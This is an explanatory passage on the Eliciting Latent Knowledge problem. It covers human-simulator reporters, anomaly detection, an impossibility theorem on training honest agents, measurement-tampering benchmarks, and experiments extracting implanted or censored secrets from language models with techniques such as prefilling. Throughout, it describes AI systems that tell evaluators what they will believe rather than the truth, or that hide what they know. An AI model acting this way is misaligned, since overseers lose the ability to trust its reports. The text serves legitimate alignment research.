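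Anyone who had a method that met these modest-sounding demands could apply it repeatedly. Let B₀ be the set of cases that people can already mark yes, and B₁ the set that the new reporter marks yes. Neither set contains a mistake, so B₀ ∪ B₁ doesn't either, and it is larger than B₀. The added cases can help train another predictor and reporter, which add more cases. If a suitable predictor always exists and the designers can always find it, nothing stops this process before it answers every case correctly, but Flint did not show that it would ever reach that point.

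Flint was suspicious of even the possibility that a reporter could extend "diamond" correctly to every strange situation. Unfamiliar cases make people revise their concepts, and how they revise them depends on what they want the concepts for. Flint had been at a paragliding event that distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones when a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a valid license. The organizers could extend their categories in several reasonable ways, and they chose according to their goals. The reporter would seem to need similar knowledge of human goals, though its training data contained only factual questions.

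Flint suspected that no method could meet both requirements but had no proof. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a theorem about training honest agents, but it sets this issue aside by assuming that the developers and the AI use the same variables.

Some readers objected that the repetition can't create information that was missing from the original training data. Flint agreed, and had meant the repetition as an absurd consequence of the two requirements. But Flint thought the original data might conceivably contain enough information already. Another reader calculated that if each of about 524,000 added cases had a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong, about 512 would be wrong on average, and the probability that all of them were right would be about 10^(−223). Flint accepted that the requirement of perfect safety was probably too strong.

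Other readers defended narrow elicitation by pointing out that ARC had never asked for an answer about a diamond ground to dust. A reporter could output "ambiguous" if a plan took the diamond apart and reassembled it molecule by molecule. A planner that accepted only a clear yes would avoid such plans, and could keep the diamond safe without anyone deciding how to resolve the unclear cases.

Flint replied that a reporter would still have to know which changes are harmless, and that this varies from one object to another. Moving a diamond, rotating it or turning it into its mirror image doesn't matter. But a dog that surgery had turned into its mirror image would starve despite its healthy organs, because many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms and its body could no longer use any food on Earth. An owner who asked only whether the dog was healthy might be told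 that it was.

The reporter could refuse to answer whenever a plan turns something into its mirror image. Flint thought this reasonable, but someone would have to think of that rule and then another for the next strange change. A system that refused too often would also lose out to less careful competitors.

ARC's emphasis on causal history is a partial answer. A mirror-image dog looks healthy for a very unusual reason, so a reporter that checked for unusual causes might flag it without any information about nutrition. It would probably flag the mirror-image diamond too, and the owner would then reject a harmless plan. Some such mistakes are acceptable in the vault, as long as other plans keep the diamond safe. The diamond maximizer's utility function, however, has to score every case, including the strange ones.

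## Attempts to make a system report the diamond and not its appearance

Perfect training data still leaves a tie between the honest direct translator and the human simulator, which imitates a person watching the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a difference in how the two reporters work that training could penalize. Training would minimize the sum

question-answering error + penalty.

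Since the errors are equal, training would favor whichever reporter has the lower penalty.

### Penalties on the wrong reporter

The simplest idea is to penalize complex reporters. The human simulator needs a whole model of how people picture the world and reason about it, while the translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor. Designers could widen this gap in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator would then need only a rule or two, but the simulator would still need the whole human model.

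The counterexample is a very large predictor. As the predictor grows, the human model stays the same size, but the translator may keep growing. The rule for counting the people in a room might be short if the predictor describes solid objects, longer if it describes molecules, and longer still if it describes atoms or fields. At some point the translator becomes more complex than the simulator, as in the Game of Life example, and the penalty favors the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that predictors can't keep moving to deeper levels of physics forever, but they think translation may already be quite complex for existing neural networks.

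Another penalty targets reporters that rely on late steps of the prediction. The predictor computes the later video last, after it has computed what happens to the diamond, so an honest reporter shouldn't need the video. The penalty could count all the computation needed to produce the variables a reporter reads. It would also have to count the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, a reporter could avoid most of the penalty by reading only the earliest variables and redoing the rest of the prediction itself.

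If a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has inferred that the diamond is gone. The human simulator needs the rest of the video to determine whether a person would see the rip.

The breaker answers with a more careful robber, who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. What people will believe is therefore settled before the theft. A reporter could exploit this by answering "yes" once it can establish that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. In a made-up example, the predictor works out what happens to the camera at step 30, the theft at step 60 and the last frame of video at step 100. The translator answers "no" at step 60, the ordinary human simulator answers "yes" at step 100, and the reporter that takes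 this shortcut answers "yes" at step 30.

The training cases would not include this robbery, but training on them could still produce the shortcut. People judge all of those cases correctly, so the shortcut never produces a wrong answer on them, and training may select it if it ever saves computation.

Other penalties have similar counterexamples. Designers could penalize reporters that work with too many predictors, because the translator is specific to one predictor and would produce gibberish with most others, whereas the human simulator works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. But a human simulator could include a description of its own predictor and give nonsense answers when paired with any other. This would add little complexity if the description is short.

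Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalizing computation time, because the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. They could not rule out that some training set would give the translator a lasting speed advantage. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%.

### Checking for the usual reason

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to a different question, whether the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from a set of cases in which the diamond appears because it really is in the vault. The predictor's forecasts for these cases share a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form the same stone in frame after frame, consistently across several camera angles. The designers look for an explanation of how the predictor's weights (the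 numbers adjusted in training) produce this pattern. When the forecast for a new plan shows the diamond, they check whether the same explanation applies.

For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber tampers with the camera, the picture no longer comes from that light. If the robber instead swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber made the fake look like the original.

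The check would catch a thief who replaces the diamond with a new one made from charcoal, even if the copy matched the original atom for atom. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the swap is an enormous disturbance that happens to leave the same arrangement behind.

Unlike a translator, this approach does not require anyone to find the variable for "diamond" inside the predictor. It also avoids a difficulty in Yudkowsky's proposal to define the goal as whatever causes pictures of diamonds, which required picking the stone out of a long chain of causes. Here the designers only compare how the picture arises with how it usually arises. The drawback is false alarms, as with the mirror-image diamond.

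Stated more generally, let f(x) be some number computed from the model's output on input x, such as how strongly the forecast shows a safe diamond. Let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the method has to work out how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the ordinary variation in f, and how much comes from something new.

The plan required an adequate definition of an explanation, a settled way to test whether an explanation covers a new case, and an efficient way to find explanations, and ARC had none of these. It thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would prove impossible under any plan.

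ARC also proposed small test problems. In one, a robot pushes rocks and a diamond around a grid while two cameras record colors and a pressure plate measures weight. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. A detector should flag cases where objects other than the diamond produce the right readings. ARC expected such problems to be easy tests of ELK, since little in them would make a human simulator easier to learn than a translator.

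ARC has since concentrated on how to explain a network's behavior. *Competing with sampling* describes how ARC's work in 2025 came to focus on understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. ARC wants to deduce the average from the network's structure, which should require some understanding of why the network behaves as it does. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on related work, describes the conjecture behind this, the matching sampling principle, which holds that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

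In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method that estimates the average output of wide, simple layered networks more accurately than sampling does, without running them. But these networks have random weights, so they have learned nothing about diamonds or anything else. ARC calls the result an early step and compares it to part of the base case in a proof by induction. In June 2026 it opened a contest to improve the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

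Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and described its plan in *Returning to ARC*. The plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

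The Alignment Research Center still refers readers to the ELK report for its broader agenda. But Christiano writes that ARC has recently spent little time on how to train systems according to the causes of a regularity, the part of the plan most relevant to the vault. ARC expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all. The test of whether the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason is still a proposal.

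### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

In June 2026 Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors proved a limit on training based only on behavior. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with special variables for an agent's decisions and its reward. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides.

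Applied to the vault, the diagram would have these variables:

- Y is whether the diamond is really in the vault.
- X is what the agent observes, such as the video.
- D is the agent's answer.
- E is the evaluator's best guess about Y.
- U is the reward, which is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise.

An agent, in this setting, is a rule that gives a policy for every set of circumstances, and a policy determines how the agent answers after each observation. The agent is robustly capable if its policy earns the highest expected reward in all of those circumstances. It is honest if it always gives the value of Y that it considers most probable:

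D = the y with the highest P_agent(Y = y | X).

An honest agent can be wrong, because P_agent stands for its own beliefs. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores their accurate report and disallows a valid goal. They also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent with enough information and ability gives honest answers exactly when it gives true ones. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a promising way to train honesty.

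The main proof assumes that the evaluator is always right in training but wrong in at least one situation outside it. It then compares two possible goals for the agent. Under "truth", an answer scores 1 if it is the most probable value of Y given the evidence. Under "agreement", it scores 1 if it matches E.

An agent that always gives the answer that matches the evaluator's guess also gets a perfect score for truth in training, because there the guess is always right. Feedback on its answers therefore can't distinguish it from an honest agent. Outside training, a faked picture eventually fools the evaluator, and the agent says that the diamond is safe while believing that it is gone. If a training method might produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it might produce this one.

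Feedback-based training that depends only on behavior therefore cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will reproduce those mistakes and so be dishonest.

The main result is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. The proof shows that training may produce the dishonest agent, but gives no probability that it will. It also assumes that the training method has no bias between agents that perform equally well. Real training may favor simpler or faster programs, which could make either the honest or the dishonest agent more likely. ARC's penalties were meant to bias training toward honesty, and the theorem doesn't rule them out. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internals, which Friedl and colleagues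 suggest as a possible source of feedback, though they offer no solution of their own.

The theorem assumes that the human and the agent share variables, so the tie between honesty and imitation doesn't depend on a mismatch between their concepts. It can arise even if the agent has a variable that means exactly "the diamond is in the vault".

### A vault made of Python code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) includes a dataset of short, generated Python programs in which the vault is a list that initially contains a Diamond object. A protector and a robber each change the vault or the code around it. Three checks then test whether the contents are shiny enough, whether they are hard enough, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond".

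In one program, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list. The robber removes the last item and gets only the glass. In another, the protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list and rewrites two of the vault's functions so that the vault always reports the right shine and prints "Diamond". The robber again removes the last item, which is now the diamond, but all three checks still pass.

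The training data consisted of 5,000 trusted programs, in which the checks always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted programs, in which they might not. Of the untrusted programs, 10% passed every check without a diamond. The researchers built eight versions of the dataset, each leaving out a random quarter of the harder actions. They trained a small code model to predict the checks, then tried to turn it into a detector of real diamonds without showing it the true answers for the untrusted programs.

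Several of their methods used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity:

- One probe learned to recognize programs whose checks disagreed, since a disagreement suggests a botched attempt at tampering. The researchers hoped it would also recognize successful attempts.
- Another learned to separate trusted programs that passed every check from untrusted ones that did. It would work if the fakes looked least like the trusted programs.
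- A third method first erased the direction in the model's activity that tracked whether all checks passed. It then trained a probe on the trusted programs, in the hope that the probe would find the diamond instead.
- Exclusion fine-tuning retrained the model itself. It left untrusted programs with a failed check out of the training for the overall verdict, so that the model would have less reason to base that verdict on signs of tampering.

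Roger and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it would rank a random real diamond above a random fake. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. In their discussion of the results, the researchers put none of the four close to the performance of a probe trained on the true answers, but in their summary table they say that all four came close.

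Results on three other datasets were less encouraging. In one, an AI in a story either earns a profit or tricks an auditor into believing it has. Probes trained on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank the fakes above the real successes. They had learned from easy examples and generalized the wrong way. In another dataset, where a function could pass its tests and still be wrong, no method significantly narrowed the gap to the probe trained on the true answers.

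The vault programs don't test the hard case, in which a human concept has no simple counterpart in the model. Whether the list contains a Diamond object is a plain fact about the code, and the model easily learned to detect it when the researchers supplied the true answers. The researchers call this dataset their least realistic and warn that methods may succeed on it by exploiting patterns absent from more realistic data.

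### Language models that withhold what they know

Other experiments look at language models that use information but won't state it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to keep a secret. The first gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. The second followed an encoded instruction but wouldn't reveal it. The third gave advice suited to a man or to a woman while denying it knew the user's gender.

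A smaller language model acted as auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret using one elicitation technique at a time. One technique, prefilling, starts the audited model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and lets the model finish. Another makes the audited model write the user's next message, on the theory that its training to keep secrets applies mainly to its own replies.

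When the auditor asked for the secret directly, these two techniques had success rates above 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. They did much worse on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word, though asking for it in another language helped.

Methods that read the models' internals also improved the auditor's guesses in most settings, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without activating its secret, which leaves little for these methods to detect. In an earlier draft, these methods worked unrealistically well on the secret-word model because its narrow training had left traces of the secret in its activity. The researchers fixed this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat data.

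This experiment doesn't test the hard case either. Each secret was a word, a gender or a short instruction, which the models could already express in human language. The experimenters had also implanted the secrets, so the models may have been poor stand-ins for systems that withhold information for other reasons.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) did not implant anything themselves but studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often give false answers or refuse to answer, but they sometimes tell the truth, which suggests that they have the information.

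The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 subjects and picked the 100 on which the Qwen3 32B model was least accurate. They used ten of these to tune their techniques and the other 90 for the test. An uncensored model supplied more than 1,500 facts for comparison, and another model checked those facts.

Three techniques most reliably made the answers more truthful. The first put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the new question. The second retrained the model on honest answers about other subjects. The third dropped the chat format and gave the model a text that quoted a censored AI, criticized its reply and then introduced an unbiased AI's answer for the model to complete. The strongest techniques also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed all the false answers.

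Casademunt and colleagues also asked the censored models to judge whether their own answers were false, and the models did this nearly as well as an uncensored model could. In the vault, this would be like a reporter that answers that the diamond is safe but, when asked whether that answer was false, answers yes.

The experiment is more natural than the one with implanted secrets. It still doesn't test the hard case, because the censored facts are about events that people have already described, and the models can state them in ordinary words when they answer truthfully.
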